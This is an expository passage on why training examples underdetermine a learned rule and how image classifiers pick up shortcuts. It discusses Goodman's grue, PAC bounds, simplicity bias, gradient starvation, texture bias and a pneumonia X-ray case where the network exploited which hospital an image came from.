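The failures described so far had particular causes, such as the grass beside a highway or the intensive care that patients with asthma received. Better data would have prevented some of them. But there is also a general argument that examples can't determine the intended concept by themselves unless they cover every possible case. It has four steps:

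1. More than one rule fits any set of examples that leaves some cases out, and these rules disagree about the missing cases.
2. Nothing in the examples shows which of these rules the designers meant.
3. The learner's answers on the missing cases therefore depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well.
4. Nothing guarantees that this bias matches what the designers had in mind.

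### Counting the rules

Suppose the shop's program receives only three yes/no facts about each photo: whether the object has a handle, whether the table is wooden, and whether the object is taller than it is wide. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A rule assigns "mug" or "bowl" to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, most of them very odd.

Each labeled case the program sees eliminates half of the remaining rules, so after six cases only 4 of the 256 are left. All four fit the six cases, but on the two unseen ones they produce every possible pair of answers: mug and mug, mug and bowl, bowl and mug, bowl and bowl. On each unseen case, two rules output "mug" and two output "bowl", so a majority vote would tie.

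The same thing happens with larger numbers. If k cases are unseen, 2ᵏ rules remain. They split evenly on each unseen case, because every rule that labels it "mug" has a counterpart that labels it "bowl" and is otherwise identical.

In this example the designers could simply go and find the two missing cases. The original photo session doesn't allow that. If every mug has a handle and stands on wood, and no bowl does either, the first two facts always agree. Only four of the eight cases can then occur, and 2⁴ = 16 rules fit all of them. Sixteen rules remain after four photos that show the four cases, and sixteen would still remain after four million. Four of the sixteen ignore the object's height:

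| The rule answers "mug" if there is | Handle, white table | No handle, wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| a handle | mug | bowl |
| a wooden table | bowl | mug |
| a handle and a wooden table | bowl | bowl |
| a handle or a wooden table | mug | mug |

The other twelve also use the height in some of the unseen cases. Real photos leave far more room for disagreement. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No collection of photos could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

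### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about human reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, and people infer that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after that date will be blue. The same observations support both predictions equally well.

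Goodman argued that whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words one takes as basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the concept is artificial. Suppose the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours. "Green" then needs the date in its definition. A thing is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions. This reason lies in people's history with the word, so a learner without that history could not discover it by looking at emeralds, however many it saw.

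Which rule looks simple therefore depends on the vocabulary, and a network's vocabulary is pixels and weights. The colour of a table is easy to compute from pixels, but the shape of a mug seen from any angle is much harder. The vocabulary can also exclude a rule altogether. A network that receives no information about dates cannot learn "grue", so the encoding of the examples is one source of bias.

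### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the argument into machine learning in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A program that chooses rules only by whether they fit the examples ends up with the tied vote described above, so it can repeat what it has seen but can't classify anything new. It therefore needs a bias, which Mitchell defined, in a passage that Gordon and DesJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples.

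But a bias can be wrong. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that if designers choose an unsuitable language for describing concepts, the intended concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. A program that receives only the table's colour and the object's height cannot express "has a handle". They suggested letting the program extend its own language, with advice from several sources of knowledge. This helps, but the program then needs some basis for preferring one extension over another, just as it needed one for preferring one concept over another.

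For neural networks, the language is the set of rules that the network can compute with some setting of its weights. Denker and Wittner (1988), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, estimated the size of this set. They imagined a huge number of copies of a network, each with different weights, and treated training as discarding every copy that gets an example wrong. With N yes/no inputs there are 2^N possible cases and 2^(2^N) possible rules, and each example eliminates at most half of the rules on average. A network that could compute every rule would therefore have to be trained on all 2^N cases before only one rule was left, and there would then be no new cases to generalise to.

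A useful network must therefore be unable to compute most rules. If it can compute only 2^S of them, about S examples might be enough. For a fully connected network with L layers of N units each, Denker and Wittner's rough estimate is

S ≲ L · N² · log₂ N

With 20 inputs and two layers of 20 units, this gives 2 × 400 × 4.3, or about 3,500. A network that could compute every rule would need all 2²⁰ cases, more than a million. The architecture therefore excludes most rules before training starts.

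They added that the last remaining rule would "presumably generalize correctly" to the other cases. That is true only if the network could compute the intended rule and each new example eliminates more rules. In the shop's photos, examples after the first four distinct cases eliminate none.

In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) searched through every network in a small family whose weights could take only two values. They found that the average rate at which accuracy rose with more examples depended only on the mix of good and bad rules in the family before learning began.

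There was also early evidence that networks and people have different biases. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (1987), reported that when a network had more units than a task required, it usually didn't arrive at the symmetric, local solutions that people seem to prefer. If training started from such a "human" solution, a small disturbance usually made the network drift away from it. However, designers could build in a preference for particular symmetries. The counting argument shows only that some bias must determine which rule a network learns, and experiments are needed to find out which rules training favours in practice.

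### Is every learner equally good?

According to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, published in 1996, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible rules.

For example, suppose the four rules that remain for the program with two unseen cases are equally likely to be true. Whatever the program answers, both answers are right under one rule, one answer is right under two rules, and both are wrong under the remaining rule. On average, the program gets one of the two answers right, and so would a program that gave the opposite answers.

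The theorem assumes that the learner is scored only on cases outside the training set, that each answer counts simply as right or wrong, and that the way the examples are supplied reveals nothing more about the true rule. Most importantly, it gives every possible rule equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the label of each case is an independent coin toss. If that were so, the cases already seen would contain no information about the others.

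The theorem's equal weighting doesn't match the real world. Two photos of the same mug from slightly different angles nearly always deserve the same label, and a learner that assumes so will do better than one that assumes the opposite. The theorem shows that when one learner does better than another on new cases, it must be because its bias suits the problem. It doesn't show that learning is hopeless, although people sometimes cite it that way. The underdetermination argument is more modest and doesn't need the equal weighting. It needs only one wrong rule that fits the examples and that the learner's bias favors.

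### What Valiant could guarantee

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant showed in *A Theory of the Learnable* that learning from examples can come with a mathematical guarantee. This result doesn't contradict the argument above, because it answers a different question.

The guarantee concerns a learner that picks any rule, from a fixed list of H rules, that fits all its examples. The true rule must be on the list, and the examples must be independent random draws. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the cases that such draws produce. The chance that a particular bad rule fits one example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is less than H · e^(−εm). In the form that textbooks now use, this chance stays below δ if

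m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln H + ln(1/δ))

With the 256 rules of the shop example, an error of at most 10 per cent (ε = 0.1) and a 5 per cent risk of bad luck (δ = 0.05), this comes to 10 × (5.55 + 3.00), or 86 examples. The shop trained its program on 200 photos. If they were drawn at random, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that any rule that fits them all will be right on at least nine out of ten further photos from the same session.

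The table-colour rule passes this test easily. The guarantee holds for any mix of photos, even an unknown one, as long as the mix is the same in training and in use. The colleague's new photos change the mix, so the guarantee no longer applies. The mix has to stay the same because, in the proof, a bad rule is eliminated only when the random draws keep producing cases it gets wrong. If training never produces such cases, the rule can remain after any number of examples.

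Even when the mix of cases stays the same, the permitted errors can all occur in one kind of situation. A steering network could be wrong at every bridge and still be right on 99.9 per cent of the road. To limit errors in a situation that makes up one case in 10,000, the designers would have to set ε below 1/10,000. Even with only 256 rules on the list, the formula would then require more than 85,000 examples instead of 86.

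### Did the network fail?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further in their 1992 article, which they illustrated with the tank story. They argued that when a network makes an unexpected association, one could equally well conclude that it has failed to generalise or that it was "acting on a different definition of 'type'" all along. Their argument starts from intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. The test works because most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable.

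They concluded that for a network to share people's sense of appropriate generalisation, it must also share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and even socialisation. In the version in Hubert Dreyfus's book, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also quotes, a network must share "our commonsense understanding of the world". This is a weaker demand, since a machine might conceivably have common sense without anything like a brain's size or wiring.

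The Dreyfuses were right that a network makes no mistake about its examples if it learns the colour of the table. But the designers' intention is also a fact, even though it isn't in the data, so the shop could reasonably say that its program had failed.

The Dreyfuses' conclusion about brains is harder to defend, at least for a single task. To agree with people about mugs and bowls, a program only needs a rule that gives the same answers as theirs. Pomerleau's improved driving network learned to rely on the lane marking, and it bore little resemblance to a brain. The Dreyfuses could have replied that Pomerleau had to foresee the distractions himself, and that the network still failed when the road changed in a way he hadn't foreseen. If a system has to cope with everything that people cope with, nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, and a shared upbringing may be the only practical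 way to acquire them. That is a reasonable worry about general-purpose machines, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

### People and monkeys

In *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, Pavel, Gluck and Henkle compared people and networks directly. They asked 78 people to diagnose imaginary patients from four symptoms, each present or absent, which makes 16 possible patients. The participants practised on eight of them, four with disease A and four with disease B, and then diagnosed all 16 in a test.

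One rule that fits the eight practice patients is to diagnose A if the last two symptoms are both present or both absent, and B otherwise. A clumsier rule that uses only the first three symptoms also classifies all eight correctly. The two rules give opposite answers for each of the eight new patients.

Half of the participants, 39 people, learned to classify the practice patients reliably. Of these, 15 then diagnosed the new patients in line with the rule about the last two symptoms, and the rest generalised in other ways. They presumably had broadly similar brains and had grown up among other people, so a shared human background wasn't enough to make them all generalise the same way. This doesn't refute the Dreyfuses, who claimed only that such a background was necessary. People also can't apply much common sense to abstract lists of symptoms, and they would surely agree more about photographs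 of tanks.

The researchers then computed every solution available to the smallest network that could learn the practice patients, one with two hidden units. The 18 solutions produced eight different patterns of answers on the new patients. Only three of those patterns also occurred among the people, about as many as one would expect by chance. Making the network as small as possible, a natural way to bias it toward simple rules, didn't reproduce the human preference here.

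Pavel and colleagues suspected that the starting point mattered, because people's early guesses seemed to influence the rule they ended up with. In preliminary trials, they chose starting weights that often led a network to a particular person's final rule. However, they had found those weights by training the network on that person's answers to all 16 patients, including the eight test cases. The trials therefore show that a suitable starting point can exist, but not that anyone could find it without already knowing the person's answers to the test cases.

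Monkeys share much of the human visual system but little of human upbringing, so they provide a different test. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. After practice with 20 to 100 examples, depending on the monkey, all seven responded correctly to new slides significantly more often than chance the first time they saw them. Three also did well on a different collection of slides.

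The monkeys' mistakes suggested that they had often relied on the colour red, a much simpler cue than the concept of a person, even though their performance looks like strong evidence that they had learned the concept. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* (2015) similarly notes that members of a category such as "person" look alike in many ways, so an animal in this kind of experiment may classify new pictures correctly without any abstract idea of what the members have in common.

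This result gives the Dreyfuses' view some support, since the monkeys apparently learned an unintended cue even though their brains are much closer to ours than any network is. But the monkeys also agreed with people on most pictures, which is more than one would expect if agreement required a human upbringing. The experiment can't fully distinguish between these interpretations. Even a high score on a new collection of slides is weak evidence of a shared concept if the cue is common in that collection too.

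### Real data and networks are not arbitrary

The usual reply is that the 256 rules, and Wolpert's average over every possible rule, include many rules that no sensible learner would consider. Real data are highly structured, and engineers design networks to exploit that structure.

This worked well in an experiment at Bell Labs. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) reports simulations of the "contiguity problem", in which a network classifies a row of zeros and ones by the number of blocks of consecutive ones. Connecting each hidden unit to only a small part of the row steadily improved the network's accuracy on new examples. The restriction suits the task because one can count the blocks by checking only two neighbouring positions at a time. Each block begins either where a one follows a zero or at the start of the row.

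*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* makes the same argument about convolutional networks, whose small filters favour edges and shapes over the overall brightness of a picture. It adds that the design took some inspiration from the brain, which partly supports the Dreyfuses, although they demanded a much closer resemblance. It also cites Torralba and Efros (2011), who trained another type of classifier to recognise cars from one large photo collection. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they tested it on cars from another collection. The drop was large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars that carried over.

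This reply works well against rules like "grue". Hardly anyone worries that an image classifier will reverse its answers on a certain date, and a mild preference for simple, stable rules is enough to exclude most of the 256. The reply works much less well against the colour of the table, because the colour is real and easy to see, and in many photo collections the background is a good guide to the object. A bias that helps a network find real regularities will also help it find the ones its designers didn't want.

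## Which regularity does training pick when several fit?

The counting argument shows that several rules fit the shop's photos, but not which one a network will learn. Training favours some regularities over others in a fairly predictable way. If the shop trained twenty networks, all twenty would probably use the table. If training picked a rule at random, the shop could expect some of them to use the object's shape instead.

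### A classifier with two inputs

Two numbers per photo are enough to show the bias. Let the label y be +1 for a mug and −1 for a bowl. The first number, a, measures the artefact, the colour of the table, and always equals 2y. The second number, c, measures the intended feature, the object's shape, and always equals y. So both agree with every label, but the artefact is twice as large. The classifier computes

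score = u · a + v · c

and answers "mug" if the score is positive. Its weights are u for the artefact and v for the intended feature. The score multiplied by the label is the margin, m, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the answer becomes more clear-cut. Here m = 2u + v for every photo.

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), instead of the squared error. This loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Each step of gradient descent changes them as follows:

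u ← u + η · 2 · g

v ← v + η · 1 · g

where g = 1/(1 + e^m)

If both weights start at zero and the step size η is 0.1, the margin is 0 and g is 0.5, so the first step raises the artefact's weight to 0.10 and the other weight to 0.05. In the second step g is about 0.44, and the weights become 0.19 and 0.09. Apart from rounding, the artefact's weight is always double the other.

The general result behind this is that if a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent tends towards the weights with the largest margin for their overall size. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites this result from earlier work. The direction of those weights is the one that minimises u² + v² while giving every photo a margin of at least 1, which here gives u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. A classifier that used only the shape would also get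 every photo right, but it would need v = 1 to reach the same margin, which makes u² + v² five times as large.

The artefact therefore supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the margin and the intended feature only 0.2. The artefact's size counts twice, because it makes the weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. If a colleague photographs mugs on the white table and bowls on the wooden one, the margin becomes −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and every answer is wrong. The classifier did learn something about shape, but shape always contributes less to the margin than the table does. Even an artefact of size 1.1 would make every answer wrong when reversed, because it supplies 0.55 of the margin and shape supplies 0.45.

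With only two inputs, the designers could fix this by multiplying c by three. They can't do that with a photograph, because no single number in it measures the shape of a mug.

The result is worse if the intended feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Suppose the assistant occasionally mistakes a mug without a handle for a bowl, puts it on the white table and labels it "bowl". The table still agrees with the label, but the shape doesn't. On those photos the margin is 2u − v, so any weight on the shape makes the smallest margin smaller. The best weights are now u = 0.5 and v = 0.

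Only the intended feature's share of the total weight tends to zero. If a fraction p of the photos have this fault, v itself levels off near ½ ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.1 when p is 0.1, while u keeps growing. The share shrinks very slowly because u grows only with the logarithm of the training time.

| Training data | Artefact's weight | Intended feature's weight | Answers after the artefact reverses |
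|---|---|---|---|
| Both always agree with the label | 0.4 | 0.2 | All wrong |
| Only the intended feature sometimes disagrees | 0.5 | 0 | All determined by the artefact |
| Only the artefact sometimes disagrees | 0 | 1 | All right |

In the last row, even a few photos of mugs on the white table would move the weight to the shape, given a linear classifier and enough training. Networks with hidden layers make this shift less reliably.

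### How one feature starves another

The factor g in the formulas is the strength of the training signal. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 when the margin reaches 4. Both weights depend on the same g, and the artefact produces most of the margin, so the artefact shrinks g before the classifier has learned much about the shape. When the margin reaches 4, v is only 0.8, whereas without the artefact it would have to be 4.

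*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and described it for features that occur with different frequencies. A feature that appears in every example of a class quickly reduces the error on all of them, including the few that also contain a rarer feature, so the network learns the rarer one slowly. For example, a network could be slow to learn a mug's handle if the handle is visible in only some of the photos, while the table is visible in all of them.

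Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a precise meaning. Write k₁ for the strength of one feature and z₂ for how strongly the trained network responds to another. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(k₁²) < 0

so that strengthening the first weakens the response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof covers a simplified model of very wide networks, whose output is a linear function of their weights.

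They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

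In a second experiment, a network had to tell coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no rule based on the digit could score more than 75 per cent. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent on the test images, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network that saw the digits in grey.

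Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs. This stops colour alone from making the margin too large, so some signal remains for learning the digit. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. When they erased the digits and left only the colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network had also learned the digits. This supports the starvation account, because the penalty helped without making colour less informative. However, the researchers chose the settings using images like those in the test. Colour was also the better predictor in the training data, so the ordinary network's preference for it isn't evidence of a bias towards easy features.

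Starvation can also help when the strongest feature remains reliable in use, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning accidental details. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. The positions still contain everything it needs to learn chess, but it no longer makes the errors it would learn from.

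### Simple features against reliable ones

The two-input classifier relied on the artefact because its number was larger. Real features seldom have a size like this, so researchers have looked for other properties that make training favour one feature over another. One candidate is simplicity. For example, colour is a much simpler test than shape for telling white swans from bears, though it fails on polar bears.

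Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary must have to separate the classes using that feature. Their simplest feature had all positive examples on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other, so one piece was enough. In a more complex feature, the two classes alternated in five bands, which takes four pieces. They built examples with 50 features, one simple and 49 complex, and each feature alone predicted the label perfectly.

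To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a much wider network. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and again scored 100 per cent.

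They then repeated the experiment with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photo of a vehicle at the bottom, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four well-known image networks all relied on the digit alone. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photos.

The largest-margin result for linear classifiers doesn't explain this. These networks used only the simple feature, although combining all 50 features would have given them a much larger margin. Shah and colleagues also proved that training a small network with one hidden layer on an artificial dataset puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature.

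The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset it could give only 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new examples, although the researchers had searched through many training settings for the best ones. On the training examples, the networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, more than the simple feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. Once a network has memorised an exception, it has no error left to learn from, which would explain why the exceptions didn't push the networks towards the complex features, as they would have pushed a linear classifier.

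Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how reliable an easy feature must be for a network to favour it over a more reliable hard one. Each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained the easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract, and the second half contained the hard one, which needs several layers. They fixed the hard feature's rate of agreement with the label at 90 per cent and varied the easy feature's from 50 to 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, the network already relied more on the easy feature, although the hard one was more reliable.

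They also found that the preference could be predicted from the network before training. They trained networks on artificial pictures in which two of three properties (colour, shape and surface texture) always agreed with the label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. When a simple classifier was applied to the hidden layers of untrained networks with random weights, it could read off colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. So a feature that is easy to read from the hidden layers before training has a head start, and starvation can then make that advantage last.

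These experiments used artificial data because the researchers had to know exactly which features each example contained. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can also be a problem in data without any obvious shortcut. If one group's examples are harder for a network to learn than another's, the bias can harm that group even when both groups are equally common in the training data.

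The details of training also seem to affect which regularity a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network as it trained on coloured digits. It learned the colour almost at once, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour, while computing each update from a smaller batch of examples reduced it.

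Their mathematical model treats each example as a player that reinforces either the artefact or the intended feature. In this model, updates computed from all the examples at once favour the artefact, and updates from small random batches favour the intended feature. But the model assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which is a large assumption when the question is how a network comes to use one feature rather than the other. Batch size may explain some of Hermann and Lampinen's result, since they computed every update in the experiment with zeros and ones from all 256 examples. It is unlikely to explain Shah and colleagues' result with the unreliable simple feature, because their search over training settings included batch size.

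### Texture and shape

The best-known case in ordinary photographs involves networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested many researchers' assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same images.

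| | Answered by shape | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Those answers were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

Texture, unlike the wooden table, is a real regularity, because elephants have the same kind of skin in new photographs as in old ones. The networks had learned to rely on it much more than people do, which causes errors mainly on drawings, silhouettes and other pictures without the usual surface.

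A network can also do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shapes. One that could only look at patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of anything, had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of the photos, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photos answered by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photos. Both networks had the same architecture, so the architecture was not what had kept the original network from using shapes.

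Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias toward texture to how engineers prepare the photos. The usual procedure trains the network on random pieces of each photo, some as small as 8 per cent of its area. A piece that small may show plenty of a dog's fur but seldom its outline. Training on pieces from the centre of each photo instead raised the share of answers based on shape from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Larger random pieces, combined with distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2 per cent but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

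Changing the architecture made less difference. When Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutional filters with attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh nearby parts of an image according to their content, the share of answers by shape fell from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. They also trained networks to name either the large or the small letter in images of large letters made up of small ones, and the networks learned the large letters at least as accurately. The bias towards texture therefore comes mostly from the training photos and their preparation, rather than being built into convolutional networks. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favoured shape over texture in their artificial pictures.

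More recent work questions whether "texture" was the right word. An image of a cat with elephant skin makes a network choose between two cues, which does not show how well it would do with either cue alone. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much worse people and networks performed. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and architectures reduce this reliance substantially. They also found that networks for everyday photos depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

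The two findings are closer than their titles suggest, because a network can detect both local shapes, such as the curve of an ear, and small patches of fur without the outline of the whole animal. However, the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture no longer holds up.

### Where in a network the shortcut forms

An image network processes a photo in a sequence of layers, and a shortcut could arise in any of them. To find out where shortcuts arise, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided several networks into six blocks of layers. In one experiment they blended a clearly visible handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photo. The digit indicated the category in nearly all the training photos but was random in the test photos. ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3 per cent of the test photos when it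 was trained with random digits and 25.3 per cent when it was trained with informative ones.

They then trained hybrids, in which some blocks were trained on photos with random digits and the rest on photos with informative digits. They trained both versions of each network side by side with the same settings, so only the photos differed. If a hybrid's error is low, the blocks trained on informative digits can't be enough to produce the shortcut on their own.

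When the first five blocks of ResNet-18 learned from random digits and only the last layer from informative ones, practically all of the extra error disappeared. Little in their training pushed the earlier blocks to pick out the digit in the corner, so the last layer received hardly any information about it to use as a shortcut. The opposite hybrid, with the first five blocks trained on informative digits and the last layer on random ones, removed about three quarters of the extra error, which works out to a drop in the error rate from 25.3 to roughly 9 per cent.

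Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the shortcut is spread across several blocks. Earlier blocks make the artefact available, and later ones, especially the last layer, lose the intended features. Where networks encoded the artefact also depended on the task. They encoded the digit in the corner fairly early, but when they had to recognise hair colour and the artefact was the person's gender, they did most of the encoding just before the last layer. This makes sense, since a network can detect a digit in a fixed position with much less processing than it needs to judge a person's gender. Because the location varies, repairing the same part of the network is unlikely to work for every task.

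### Intended features that networks encode but underuse

The hybrid with the retrained last layer did so well that its earlier blocks almost certainly still contained most of the information about the objects. Hermann and colleagues had found something similar in networks that classified images by texture. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the hidden layers to identify the shape in the images with mixed cues. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it identified the shape correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, although AlexNet itself answered more often by texture. For ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent. In both networks, the information about shape decreased in the layers closer to the output.

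So a network that relies on the wrong feature may still have learned the right one. This weakens the strongest reading of gradient starvation, in which the network never discovers the intended feature. It also limits what the shuffling experiments can show. Shah and colleagues showed that the vehicle photos had no effect on the network's answers, but a hidden layer may encode a feature that the answers don't depend on.

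However, the presence of a feature in a hidden layer is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, so some of what a simple classifier finds in a trained network may have been there before training. They also found that training sometimes made an unused feature harder to read than it had been under random weights, even when that feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks in Tsoy and Konstantinov's main experiments also had an advantage, because they had been trained on ImageNet before they saw photos with a digit in the corner.

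A network may not encode hard-to-extract features at all. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with rows of zeros and ones, the easy feature could be read from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for the task, but the hard feature could be read only when the network was using it. A more powerful classifier did little better at recovering the hard feature. Retraining just the last layer can therefore correct a network only if its earlier layers already compute the intended feature.

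## How can one find out what a network has learned?

The researchers who put digits in the corners of photos knew which artefact to look for, but nobody has a list of the artefacts in a real collection, and a held-out test can't reveal them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured how misleading that test can be. They trained a network to find breast cancer in images of tissue from two hospitals, and picked the images so that 98 per cent of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancerous ones from the other. The network classified 99 per cent of the held-out images correctly. When they tested it on equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital, its accuracy was 55.3 per cent overall and 9.2 per cent in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and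 diagnosis.

They could run the second test only because they knew which hospital each image came from and suspected that it mattered. Other tests require less of this knowledge, but all of them miss some shortcuts.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

The most direct check is to test the network on data from another source. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its score, as in the pneumonia project of the 1990s, was the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on images from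 Indiana.

The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at its own hospitals, and the 0.931 is the score that needs explaining. The Indiana figure is rough, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. If someone draws one image with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection, in about 73 per cent of cases the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right. In another 25 per cent of cases, both images come from the same place, and the rule gets half credit for a tie. Its expected score is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which ignores the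 X-ray, it scored 0.861.

A network can easily apply such a rule, since another network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit the difference between sources, the study used five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every collection, and only the split of cases between the two sources varied.

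| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the source of an image revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the sources it was trained on. It also did worse on the Indiana images after training with any of the unequal splits than with the equal one. Each Indiana score is uncertain by almost 0.1, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the source.

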